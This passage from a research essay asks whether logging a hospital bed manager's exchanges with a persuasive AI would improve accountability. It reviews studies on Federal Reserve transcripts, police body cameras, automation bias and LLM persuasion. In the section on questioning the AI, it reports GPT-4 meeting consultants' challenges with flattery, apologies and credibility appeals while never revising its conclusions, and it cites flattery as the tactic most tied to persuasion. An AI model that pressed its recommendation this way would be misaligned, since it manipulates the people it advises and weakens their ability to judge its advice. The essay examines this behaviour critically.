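Neither result is fully secure. As a check, Hansen and colleagues reran their analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990. Newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion appeared to rise at that date too, by 47%, although the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Their time on data topics did not rise in this check, so that measure is better evidence of preparation. The evidence that newcomers went along with Greenspan more often lost statistical significance when the researchers used 70 topics instead of 40, and also when they directly coded who had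 objected instead of estimating disagreement.

To find out which effect was stronger, the researchers measured influence with a method like the one search engines use to rank web pages. Members scored highly if their colleagues later talked about the topics they had raised. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, including on Greenspan, and the researchers concluded that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. However, a member who correctly guessed what Greenspan would talk about next, and raised it first, would also score as influential. The researchers also say the result does not show that monetary policy improved.

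### Fewer objections

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, looked at disagreement more directly. A member could object to one of Greenspan's proposals and then vote for it, so they used records of what members said as well as how they voted. They found that members were less likely to voice dissent once they knew about the transcripts. Their 2004 working paper reports this for both the interest rate and the committee's stated leaning on future changes.

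The counts come from *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006), which uses Meade's data on voting members. Each period in the table covers 32 meetings.

| Dissents from the chairman's proposal | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Governors, in discussion | 17 | 5 |
| Presidents, in discussion | 31 | 22 |
| Governors, in the vote | 16 | 2 |
| Presidents, in the vote | 19 | 11 |

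The committee changed interest rates ten times in the later period and only five times in the earlier one, so quieter times seem unlikely to be the explanation. By contrast, Hansen and colleagues found no average change in disagreement, which they estimated from the topics members discussed. They may therefore have missed objections that a reader of the transcripts would notice.

The decline also appears in a longer series. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) covers 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Governors disagreed with the chair 29% of the time before the change. Afterwards, their rate of disagreement fell by about ten percentage points, more than twice the fall among presidents.

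The transcripts may not be the only cause of this. Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026), in *Reading the Room with AI*, estimated disagreement from the wording of the discussion. Their index averaged 0.43 before the change and 0.24 after it, but it had been falling since the early 1980s and kept falling until the early 2000s, so some of the drop would probably have happened anyway.

Decisions can also improve when members object less, if the objections they drop are bad ones. Iaryczower and colleagues tried to estimate this with a model in which each member has some skill, a leaning towards high or low rates, and a concern for reputation. They estimated that publishing the transcripts made members more likely overall to recommend the right policy. Members who wanted to look competent and impartial held back their usual leanings, so the presidents, who tended to favor higher rates, moved closer to the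 governors.

The gain was uneven, because publication led to fewer errors when the economy needed lower rates but more when it needed higher ones. Someone who worried mainly about inflation might therefore prefer secrecy. The estimate also has no outside check on which recommendations were right. The model derives this from economic forecasts and the recommendations themselves, so a mistake that most of the committee shared could count as correct.

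Publication also made the presidents more attentive to their own regions. After 1993, they favored lower interest rates when unemployment in their district was high compared with the national figure, a pattern that was not statistically clear before. Presidents answer to regional boards as well as to a national audience, so they may have been speaking partly to readers in their districts. Similarly, a bed manager who expects both an ethics committee and a patient's lawyer to read the log could cater to whichever reader matters more to the manager's career.

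### Talk that leaves the record

Members who object less in a recorded meeting may have changed their minds, or they may have settled the matter beforehand. Greenspan predicted that publication would encourage private talks before meetings. Swank and colleagues reached the same result with a mathematical model in which experts want to look competent and open disagreement suggests that somebody is wrong. When the public can read the debate, the experts meet in private first, then present a united front. If everyone attends the private meeting, the public learns nothing from the transcript that it couldn't learn from the decision. If only some attend, they may settle on a position without hearing what the others know.

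The governors had the opportunity to do this. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, wrote that Greenspan used to visit each governor before a meeting to explain his views. Later, the governors discussed policy at their own board meeting the day before the committee met, and Meyer remembered those talks as a more genuine exchange than the committee meeting. The regional presidents did not take part. This fits the sharper fall in dissent among governors. It also fits a longer count by Calomiris (2020), in which governors cast 208 dissenting votes from 1957 to 2013, but only 4 of them from 1994 onwards. Calomiris argues that members negotiate embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting.

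This is suggestive evidence at best. Meyer joined after the change, so his account cannot show that private talks became more common because of it. Nobody has transcripts of the private talks to compare with the public transcripts. Hansen and colleagues point out that the committee follows a policy close to federal open-meeting law, which rules out a private meeting of all its members. Their main results became stronger when they excluded every governor except Greenspan, so private talks among governors cannot explain the changes in how presidents spoke.

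Written records may have become less informative too. The Federal Reserve publishes minutes, a summary of the discussion without most speakers' names, three weeks after each meeting. Ortiz and Rodrigo compared disagreement in the minutes with disagreement in the transcripts of the same meetings. After the change, members disagreed less, and the minutes conveyed less of the disagreement that remained. The correlation between the two records fell from 0.81 to 0.66, and a given increase in disagreement in a meeting came with a smaller increase in the minutes. But the comparison is only descriptive, and the minutes before 1993 were a shorter kind of document, which may account for part of the difference.

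The minutes still contained useful information. Ortiz and Rodrigo found that disagreement which appeared in the minutes but not in the vote improved forecasts of economic growth by about 4%, even when the forecasts already used 123 economic and financial series. A hospital could lose similar information if its managers stopped typing their doubts and left only a tidy set of reasons. The committee would then not see where the evidence for a rule was weakest.

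Outside the Federal Reserve, the evidence that officials avoid speaking on the record is even weaker. Swank and colleagues mention that Dutch politicians promise open debate before elections but bargain in private once in government. They also cite the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who was shocked by the secrecy he found in the Clinton administration, despite America's freedom of information law. Neither anecdote shows that disclosure rules made officials more secretive, since they may have been just as secretive without the rules.

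Avoiding the record is plausible in a hospital because it is so easy. A manager could paste the AI's argument into a chatbot that the hospital doesn't log, then return to type a settled answer. The manager might still decide well, but the committee would see only a quick, confident reply.

### Police body cameras

Police forces adopted body cameras partly because they hoped officers and the public would behave better on film. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock tested this with 2,224 officers in Washington, DC, randomly assigning 1,189 to wear cameras and 1,035 to work without them. They followed both groups for at least seven months.

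Officers with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 in the other group, but the researchers detected no effect on use of force, complaints from the public, arrests or court outcomes. They estimated that cameras led to 74 more uses of force per 1,000 officers a year, with a standard error of 87. The plausible range therefore runs from roughly 100 fewer to 245 more, so a modest benefit is plausible but a large one is not.

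Earlier research had raised expectations for police body cameras. According to Inlander's *A Big Test of Police Body Cameras Defies Expectations*, the most commonly cited study, a 2012 experiment in Rialto, California, suggested that cameras had a calming effect. The other randomized trials that Yokum and colleagues review had mixed results, and complaints fell in only some of them. In a series of trials in Britain and the United States, force appeared to rise at some sites and fall at others.

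Differences in method may explain some of this. Many earlier trials were small, and small trials produce large effects by chance more often. Others randomized shifts, so the same officer wore a camera one day and not the next, and habits could carry over between shifts. The Washington trial randomized officers instead, but about a third of calls still brought officers from both groups to the same scene. However, if cameras had improved everyone's behaviour, force and complaints should have fallen in both groups after the cameras arrived, and they did not.

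Yokum and colleagues also considered whether Washington was unusual. Its seven police districts differ a good deal in their rates of force and complaints, but the cameras had no detectable effect in any of them. Bystanders' phones and street cameras might already have been making officers behave better, so the researchers looked at force used at night, when fewer other cameras can record it, and again found no effect. Officers may have stopped noticing their cameras, or been focused on other things.

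The figures on force came from officers' own reports, and wearing a camera might make officers report incidents they would otherwise have left out. That could hide a real fall in force, though Yokum and colleagues doubt that unreported force changed much when reported force did not. The effect of cameras may also depend on how much freedom officers have over when to record. Washington's officers had to start recording as soon as a call came in, and the researchers found little sign that they failed to.

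### How closely these cases match a persuasion record

| Record | Who may look at it | When | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve transcripts | Anyone | After five years | A better or worse professional reputation |
| Police camera footage | Investigators of misconduct or crime | When an incident leads to an inquiry | Use as evidence |
| The hospital's log | The ethics committee, perhaps a regulator or a lawyer | Days or years later, or never | A reprimand, or nothing |

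Federal Reserve policymakers changed how they spoke even though no outsider would read their words for five years, so a long delay doesn't necessarily make a record harmless or useless. But they could be sure that their words would be published and that journalists and economists would be interested, while a bed manager can't be sure of either for a log of routine admissions.

The police footage was available much sooner and could have more serious consequences, but it still made no detectable difference. One reason may be the volume of footage. If all 1,189 officers recorded at the average rate, they would produce nearly 800,000 videos a year, and nobody would have time to watch most of them. An officer could reasonably expect that nobody would watch a particular video unless someone complained. A hospital that logs every exchange with its AI might create the same expectation.

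Even officers without cameras had to report their use of force, and the public could complain about them to the police department or an independent office. The trial therefore measured what a recording adds to existing checks, which is also what a hospital would want to know. But it measured conduct in encounters that can turn violent within seconds, whereas the bed manager has at least some time to weigh an argument and can see the record being written on the screen. The lack of an effect on force is weak evidence of whether a log would change the manager's reasoning.

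In that respect the interest-rate committee is the better guide, because its transcripts capture people responding to arguments. But its members were answering a powerful chairman, so the easiest course was to accept the proposal. The AI has no such power over the bed manager, who would look to the ethics committee instead. If that committee prefers the existing rule, the hospital equivalent of less dissent at the Federal Reserve would be the bed manager wrongly rejecting the AI's arguments more often.

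## Accountability when the adviser is a machine

Unlike the members of the interest-rate committee, who were answering one another, the bed manager is answering a machine. People who work with machines are prone to automation bias, which means relying on a machine's advice, or its lack of advice, instead of checking other available evidence. This can lead to commission errors, in which people act on bad advice that other evidence contradicts, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

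The bed manager would make a commission error by accepting the AI's claim about who registers early when the admissions data, one click away, show the opposite. If the AI never mentions patients who arrive unconscious and can't say when they fell ill, the manager might approve the new rule without noticing that it doesn't cover them, which would be an omission error. The ethics committee could find the first error by checking the AI's claim against the data. The omission is harder to find because the persuasion record doesn't mention those patients, and a committee that reads only the AI's argument may overlook them too.

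### A faulty aid in a flight simulator

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured both errors. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a simulated aircraft on target while they watched four gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid was right 88 times, silent six times and wrong six times. The researchers told these students that the aid made mistakes but the gauges and map never did. The students should therefore have ignored the aid whenever it conflicted with the gauges or map.

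On average, the students using the aid followed its wrong instructions on 3.92 of six occasions. Only one student never did, and 23% did every time. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events the aid failed to announce, whereas students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. They may have followed it because obeying a written instruction takes less attention than reading a gauge while steering. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, reports that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention, as they would for a manager with eleven patients waiting.

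Yet the aid was useful. On the 88 events where it was right, the students who had it responded correctly to 83, compared with 72 for the students without it. They also did better over all 100 events, with about 89 correct responses against 84. Someone who ignored the aid would have made no commission errors but would probably have done worse overall.

A fall in reliance on a machine is therefore an improvement in judgment only if people follow less of its wrong advice and keep using its right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) concludes that researchers have to measure both how well people catch an AI's errors and how well they leave its correct output alone. People who use a machine's advice less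 may only have become stricter, like the bed manager who accepted fewer sound arguments as well as fewer unsound ones.

### Answering for accuracy or for speed

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, tested whether accountability reduces these errors in the same kind of simulated flight by varying what the students had to answer for. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not accountable. Accountability for something narrower, such as response time or keeping the aircraft on target, did not reduce these errors.

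The researchers traced omission errors to lapses in vigilance. They traced commission errors both to failing to consider other information and to believing that the aid's judgment was superior. People who expect to be questioned have a reason to stay alert and check the gauges, but it's less obvious why that expectation would change what they believe about the aid.

For a hospital, the result means that it matters what the committee reviews. If its reports mostly list how quickly each manager answered the AI, managers will reasonably conclude that they are being held accountable for speed, and in the simulator that kind of accountability did not reduce how often people followed bad advice.

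Both errors can occur only when the aid fails, so a drop in them doesn't show whether accountable students still followed the aid when it was right. They were unlikely to stop following it in this simulator, because a correct instruction would have matched the gauges when they checked.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit in a different task. Fifty-two undergraduates searched images in a simulated combat exercise with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among accountable students.

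That is a gain in performance, and in real combat, fewer identification errors could mean fewer deaths. But accountability may not have made the students better at telling good advice from bad. An aid that is wrong four times in ten is little help, so accountable students could have protected themselves by ignoring it and searching the images on their own. If they had ignored a better adviser, they would have missed a lot of correct advice.

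### Imposed and felt accountability

Professional pilots responded differently from the students. Skitka's research group had them fly a simulated airliner with a modern automated cockpit, where they could make both kinds of error. Imposing accountability did not significantly affect their performance. But when the researchers looked at the results afterwards, they found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance and for how they dealt with the automation were more likely to double-check it against other instruments, and made fewer errors.

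This second finding is only a correlation, so it doesn't show that making people feel accountable would lead them to check more carefully. The researchers had not assigned anyone to feel accountable. Conscientious pilots may both check their instruments and feel answerable for the flight, without the feeling causing the checking. Or pilots who had checked carefully may have been happier to describe themselves as accountable. The researchers also found this pattern after the fact, when they could have compared the pilots in many other ways.

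*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported earlier results from two groups of participants. According to the abstract, people who perceived themselves as accountable were less likely to show the bias. The title suggests that accountability reduced the bias, but the finding is open to the same doubts.

Several things could explain why imposing accountability didn't help the pilots. Pilots already answer to airlines and regulators, and an experimenter's questions may add little to that. The demands may have been too weak, or the effect too small for the experiment to detect. Each explanation could also apply to an experienced bed manager. Imposing a log on hospital managers doesn't guarantee that they will feel responsible for what it contains.

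When they explained their decisions, the pilots also tended to "remember" cues that they expected in an emergency but that had never appeared. This is a good argument for keeping a record, since an ethics committee that relied on the manager's memory might get a sincere account of data the manager never opened.

Another experiment found the opposite pattern, with behaviour changing more clearly than feeling. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) found only two published studies of accountability in people working with automation, and in both a researcher was present as an authority figure. Wilkins removed the authority figure and had 40 people play a computer simulation with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, while the rest believed that nobody was collecting data.

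The two groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared with the partner and in both the player's and the partner's scores, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, which was Wilkins's measure of accountability. Comparing people who expect questions with people who think they leave no trace is close to comparing a hospital that keeps logs with one that doesn't. But Wilkins tested eleven outcomes on a small sample and calls the results inconclusive. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, which also reports on 40 people working with an AI partner, likewise found that accountable people shared more and took more time. However, sharing resources is a measure of cooperation with the machine, and neither result shows whether accountable people could tell its good advice from its bad.

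A machine's design can make people feel less responsible even when they are formally in charge. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen always listed six actions, but for some participants an AI had greyed out all but one, two or four. Participants could also reject every action. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure before answering questions about responsibility.

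Participants who could select only one action felt less morally responsible than those who had more to choose from. They also felt that they had contributed less to the outcome and understood the situation less well. Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference, so a small amount of real choice seems to have been enough to make people feel more responsible. The option to reject everything did little to increase that feeling, and participants used it only 44 times in 2,800 decisions.

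Faas and colleagues measured how responsible people felt. They did not make anyone answer for the crash, and the AI never greyed out the correct action before the final emergency, so the experiment can't show whether people who feel responsible catch more mistakes. It does suggest how a hospital could end up with accountability only on paper. If the bed manager's screen offers an "approve" button and an objection form that has no effect, the log will record the manager as the person who decided, even though the manager feels like a bystander.

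### Money and deadlines

Pressure to get the right answer can come from money or a deadline instead of a reviewer. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) studied both kinds of pressure with 302 online workers, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The workers first answered alone, then saw an AI's verdict and could change their answers. The AI was right about half of the reviews the researchers chose.

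Each worker did the task under three conditions. In the first, every correct answer earned a bonus of $0.50. In the second, every wrong answer also cost $0.80. In the third, workers had to answer correctly within 30 seconds to get the bonus. Some workers saw only the AI's verdict, others saw the verdict with the most telling words of the review highlighted, and others saw the verdict with an explanation written by ChatGPT.

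In this experiment, Haduong and Smith scored the two parts of good judgment separately. One score reflects how often workers who started out wrong switched to correct advice. The other reflects how often workers who started out right kept their answer when the advice was incorrect. The table shows how the threat of losing money changed each score.

| What accompanied the AI's verdict | Taking right advice | Resisting wrong advice |
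|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Little change | Down 6% |
| Highlighted words | Improved | No change |
| ChatGPT's explanation | Down 5% | Down 8% |

Workers who could lose money spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. With ChatGPT's explanations, they did worse on both scores. A deadline was more harmful, lowering overall accuracy and significantly reducing both scores among workers who saw ChatGPT's explanations. One worker admitted to just going along with the AI when there was a deadline.

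The payment effects were small, and the scores are noisy because each worker judged only eight reviews per condition. The task was also very hard, since people can identify fake reviews in this collection only about 55% of the time. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), however, attributes much of people's overreliance on AI to badly aligned incentives, and found that better incentives reduced overreliance and improved the joint performance of person and AI. Paying people for good decisions can evidently help, but larger penalties for mistakes do not reliably improve decisions.

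No participant in either experiment had to justify an answer, and a worker who loses 80 cents for a mistake has no audience to please. The results are therefore evidence about what extra effort achieves, but only indirect evidence about the effect of keeping a log.

### When the reviewer can see who followed the AI

A field experiment more closely resembles logging. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork to identify the objects in 50 blurred images. For each image, they chose one of 16 categories, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then keep their answer or switch to the AI's. Almog told them the AI was right 85% of the time. A personnel specialist would later score each worker, and the scores would help decide who got another job at double the pay.

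All the workers knew that the specialist would see their accuracy, and some also knew that the specialist would see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. The specialist's instructions were to consider only how accurate each worker was likely to be at the same task with the same AI. The workers knew this too, so they had no official reason to hide their use of the AI.

| | Switching hidden | Switching visible |
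|---|---|---|
| Switched, as a share of all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, when the AI disagreed with them | 64% | 56% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers more accurate than the AI alone | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Workers whose switching was visible relied on the AI less and did worse. They were no better at choosing which advice to take, because the answers they took from the AI were no more accurate and the answers they kept were less accurate. Almog checked this by cancelling, at random, 14% of the switches made by workers whose switching was hidden. This lowered those workers' benefit from the AI from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, close to the visible group's 20.3, so visibility reduced accuracy about as much as rejecting some of the AI's advice at random.

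Almog explains this with a simple model. Suppose the AI has a probability κ of being right, and a worker thinks their own answer has a probability p of being right. A worker who wants only to be accurate should switch whenever p is below κ. If the worker expects the reviewer to dislike switching, the threshold falls to κ − λ, where λ is the penalty for switching, measured in accuracy. When Almog later asked some of the workers to score one another, they penalized each point of reliance on the AI as much as losing about 0.36 points of accuracy, even though their pay depended on choosing accurate partners. With κ at 0.85 and λ at 0.36, a worker would switch only when less than 49% sure. A worker who was 60% sure would keep their own answer, even though it had a 40% chance of being wrong and the AI's had only a 15% chance.

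The workers may have expected a milder penalty from the specialist than they imposed on one another. But the model's main prediction doesn't depend on the size of the penalty, and it holds even if reviewers reward people for following the AI. In that case, workers will switch too often, which also lowers accuracy. This might happen at a hospital that has just spent heavily on its AI system.

The workers worried mostly about how they would look. When Almog let them choose a compliment for their public profile, 26% of those who expected the profile to reveal their AI use chose praise for confidence in their own judgment, compared with 12% of those whose AI use would stay private. Telling workers that the specialist already knew of their good track record made no difference. In an earlier online experiment, Almog (2025) found that people disregarded an AI's advice, and did worse, even when other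 people's opinion of them didn't affect their pay.

Almog's workers were accountable for their accuracy whether or not their switching was visible, so the experiment doesn't compare accountability with no accountability. It shows what can happen when the reviewer also learns who gave way to the AI. A persuasion record reveals this too, because it contains the manager's first objection, the AI's answer and the manager's change of mind. Admitting that the AI was right may be very useful, but having the admission on record could embarrass the manager. A manager who avoids admitting this will reject sound arguments.

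Non-experimental evidence is harder to interpret. Almog cites research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which judges used algorithmic recommendations differently when public scrutiny increased around elections, but the judges' incentives also changed at those times.

### Choosing which advice to follow

People can also follow a machine selectively, accepting its advice when it fits a prejudice. *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?* describes a survey experiment in the Netherlands in which Busuioc and Alon-Barkat found this. Participants were more willing to follow a prediction that a teacher would perform badly when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority with a negative stereotype. They were no more willing to follow an algorithm than a human expert. A count of how often people followed the advice would miss this bias because it would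 not show which advice they followed.

A later test with 1,345 civil servants did not find the same selective pattern. It took place shortly after a scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in the childcare benefits system, and the scandal may have made the civil servants more careful. That would be an effect of public accountability, but the test had no comparison group of civil servants who were unaware of the scandal.

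Busuioc and Alon-Barkat proposed a direct test, in which they would repeat the experiment and tell a random half of the participants beforehand that they were accountable. Their conference abstract gives the plan but no results. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Dharanikota and Ilango, 2026) describes another trial, which is under way. Participants forecast product demand with an AI tool, and the researchers vary whether the participant or an outside team is responsible for the tool's errors. A second experiment is meant to separate three things often combined under "accountability": who takes the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI.

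The trial's main measure is how far people move from their first forecast towards the AI's. By itself, this shows only how much they rely on the AI. The researchers will also measure forecasting errors, which should show whether any change in reliance made the forecasts more accurate.

### Something better to check

The experiments differ in many ways, but access to a reliable check on the machine's advice could explain much of why accountability helped in some and pressure or visibility failed to help in others. Students in the flight simulator had gauges that were never wrong. If accountability made them look at the gauges more often, they could catch the aid's mistakes and confirm its good instructions. People judging hotel reviews or blurred images could only look at the same review or image for longer, and the extra time didn't make them more accurate. Almog's workers spent about two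 seconds more on each first answer when their switching was visible, but those answers were no more accurate.

This conjecture fits Lerner and Tetlock's conclusion that accountability makes little difference when people lack the knowledge a problem requires. But none of these experiments tested the conjecture by varying whether participants had a reliable source to check, and the pilots didn't respond to imposed accountability even though they had other instruments.

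The bed manager can check the AI's factual claim against the admissions data, and has a good reason to do so if the committee is expected to ask about them. If the data support the AI, the manager can accept that part of the argument without worrying about seeming to have given in. But the committee may use the log to count how often each manager sided with the AI. A manager who wants to look independent can then refuse a few more proposals without looking at the data.

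## When the AI argues, and the question is moral

In most of the automation experiments, the machine gave only an instruction or an answer. The AI in a persuasion record also gives reasons and answers the bed manager's objections. Part of the bed question is moral, and no one can settle that part by checking a gauge or an admissions table.

### How persuasive AI arguments are

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared language models with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. On average, the models and the humans were about equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favor (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). Results varied a lot between studies. Models seemed to do better in conversation than in single messages, but that finding comes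 from fitting several factors to only 12 results.

The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the models tested, from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are well behind those of late 2026. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites more recent papers with stronger results. In a paper by Liu and colleagues, language models were better than human participants at convincing people of both true and false statements. In two papers by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI influenced political opinions as effectively as expert political consultants and expert debaters.

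An overseer needs the AI's good arguments to persuade more often than its bad ones. Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn which advisers deserve trust. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much participants still relied on it.

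When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the AI 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the AI that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong 48%. Jones and colleagues treat the two AIs as equally persuasive in this case.

The bed manager rarely gets such feedback. The ethics committee's review could provide some, but it may come months later, and on the moral question it offers only the committee's opinion.

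Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. A committee could look for flattery in the log, but its absence would not mean that the AI had little influence. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people decided whether to approve a budget that an expert had recommended, while an AI argued against it. The counterarguments were the same for everyone, but some versions of the AI had a warm tone or tailored their explanations to the user. The most persuasive version had a neutral tone and did not tailor its explanations.

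The reasons an AI gives can also lead people to follow it more without helping them judge it better. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether students had passed a course or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. They saw facts about each person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Some got no explanation for the prediction, while others read one in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

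People who read explanations tended to follow the AI more often, but their decisions were no more accurate. The increase was clearest for neutral explanations. Those meant to be extremely persuasive had less effect, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions.

These participants learned the correct answer after every decision, but this feedback did not protect them as it had protected the people in Jones and colleagues' experiment. This may be because people can quickly use feedback to recognize an adviser that is always wrong. When an adviser is right most of the time, they have to work out which of its arguments to reject, and a fluent explanation can make the bad ones harder to spot.

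### Questioning the AI

A manager who doubts the AI's argument will probably ask it to justify itself. In *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, Walsh describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who did this. They used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment, and the researchers logged all 4,339 of their prompts.

When the consultants questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 usually defended it, first by adding supporting statistics. If a consultant persisted, it apologized, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but did not change its conclusion. If challenged further, it used a wider range of appeals to its credibility, its logic and its rapport with the user.

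An adviser should defend a correct answer under questioning, so this behavior is harmful only when the answer is wrong. Walsh describes no comparison group that checked GPT-4's answers in some other way, so it is hard to say how much the questioning itself misled people. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, and newer models may concede mistakes more readily.

The study still points to a problem with preemptive self-criticism, the response that reviewers hope to encourage. A manager who expects a review may ask the AI more questions, and each answer may add to the case for the AI's proposal. The log would then show a long, careful exchange in which the manager heard mostly one side. The researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat. The bed manager could open the admissions data or ask a colleague who has worked under a different rule.

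A conversation may also make the manager feel answerable to the AI. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), people who discussed their goals with a chatbot felt more accountable for their progress than people who answered a questionnaire on similar topics (d = 0.43). The chatbot users felt accountable for pursuing their own goals, not for agreeing with the chatbot. If people also feel accountable to an AI that argues with them, the manager has an additional audience whose views are known, and Tetlock's model predicts that people conform to such an audience.

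### AI arguments against people's moral judgments

In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI could change people's answers to two moral dilemmas. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch dilemma, pulling a switch diverts it onto a track where it kills one person instead. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a bridge into its path.

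The 130 participants, all in Japan, rated from 1 to 6 how appropriate it was to sacrifice one person to save five. They also rated their confidence and how difficult they found the judgment. Each participant then watched a recording of ChatGPT producing an argument against their answer, read the argument aloud, and judged the dilemma again. The table shows how many switched from "appropriate" to "inappropriate" or the reverse.

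| Dilemma | Aged 19–28 | Aged 65–83 | All participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 23% | 39% | 32% |
| Footbridge | 32% | 41% | 37% |

The two dilemmas did not differ significantly in how many people reversed their judgments. Tamura and colleagues had expected fewer reversals in the footbridge dilemma, because people tend to react to it with strong emotion.

Older adults seemed more likely to change sides, but the difference across both dilemmas was not statistically significant (p = .08). Their ratings did move significantly further in the switch dilemma. In the footbridge dilemma, older adults who changed sides scored lower on most of the cognitive tests than those who did not.

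In the switch dilemma, people who were less confident in their first answer were more likely to reverse it. But older adults shifted their answers further than younger ones, even though they were more confident on average. People who found the judgment difficult were more likely to reverse it in both dilemmas. Trust in AI and previous use of language models didn't predict reversals in either dilemma, so a hospital probably couldn't identify its most persuadable managers by asking how much they trust AI.

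People can change their minds for good reasons, so a reversal isn't necessarily a mistake. But the researchers prepared arguments for both sides of each dilemma and always showed participants the one opposing their answer. If one side is right, the AI argued for the wrong side to everyone who started with the right one. The confidence that helps a bed manager resist a bad argument may also make them dismiss a good one.

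The experiment probably doesn't accurately measure the AI's influence. It had no comparison group that answered twice without seeing an argument, and none that heard the same argument from a person. An experimenter also reminded participants of their first answer before showing them the case against it, which could have made them think they had answered wrongly. On the other hand, the arguments came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and were recorded, so the AI couldn't respond to objections as the hospital's AI can.

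### Moral judgment under observation

A deontological judgment follows a duty or rule, such as never harming an innocent person, even if breaking the rule would save more people. A utilitarian judgment favors whatever has the best consequences overall. In *Social observation increases deontological judgments in moral dilemmas*, Lee, Sul and Kim (2018) tested whether being watched changes which kind of judgment people make.

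Researchers told half of a group of 48 Korean students that two experimenters would watch their answers on a linked screen and write them down, supposedly because a technical fault might lose the data. The other half believed their answers were anonymous. Nobody watched either group. In dilemmas about directly injuring someone, students who thought they were being watched gave deontological answers 64% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. The two groups had answered similarly in a practice round.

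The students expected a recording but no conversation, so their situation was closer to a hospital log than Tetlock's experiments were. They also knew nothing about the observers' views, so the social contingency model predicts that they would become more self-critical. They took longer to answer and felt less confident, but they also moved towards one side, which looks more like guessing what the observers would approve of than self-criticism. Longer thought doesn't seem to explain the shift, since among the observed students, the faster ones were more likely to give deontological answers. With only 24 students in each group, these results need replication.

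Research on first impressions suggests why people might guess this way. Observers tend to see someone who refuses to cause harm as warm but less competent, and someone who accepts harm for a greater benefit as competent but cold. Jin and Peng found that Chinese students associate deontological judgments with warmth and utilitarian ones with competence. Rom and Conway (2018) found in *The strategic moral self* that people correctly predict the impression their answers will make and adjust their public answers to suit the situation.

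In one of these studies, 200 Americans imagined being interviewed for a scholarship they badly wanted (Rom, 2017, *Impression Formation and Impression Management*). Half read that the foundation valued skill, ambition and good thinking, and half that it valued kindness, helpfulness and good listening. The interviewers then posed a dilemma about a vaccine in which causing harm would save more people. The table shows participants' ratings of how appropriate it would be to cause the harm, from 1 to 7.

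| Participant's answer | Foundation values warmth | Foundation values competence |
|---|---|---|
| What the interviewers want to hear | 4.60 | 5.64 |
| What I would tell them | 4.37 | 5.40 |
| What I privately think | 5.28 | 5.16 |

The foundation's values changed what participants would say by about a point but left their private opinions almost unchanged. If the bed manager did the same, the committee would read an answer chosen to suit its members. But the interview was imaginary, and the questionnaire asked for public and private answers together, which may have encouraged participants to treat them as different.

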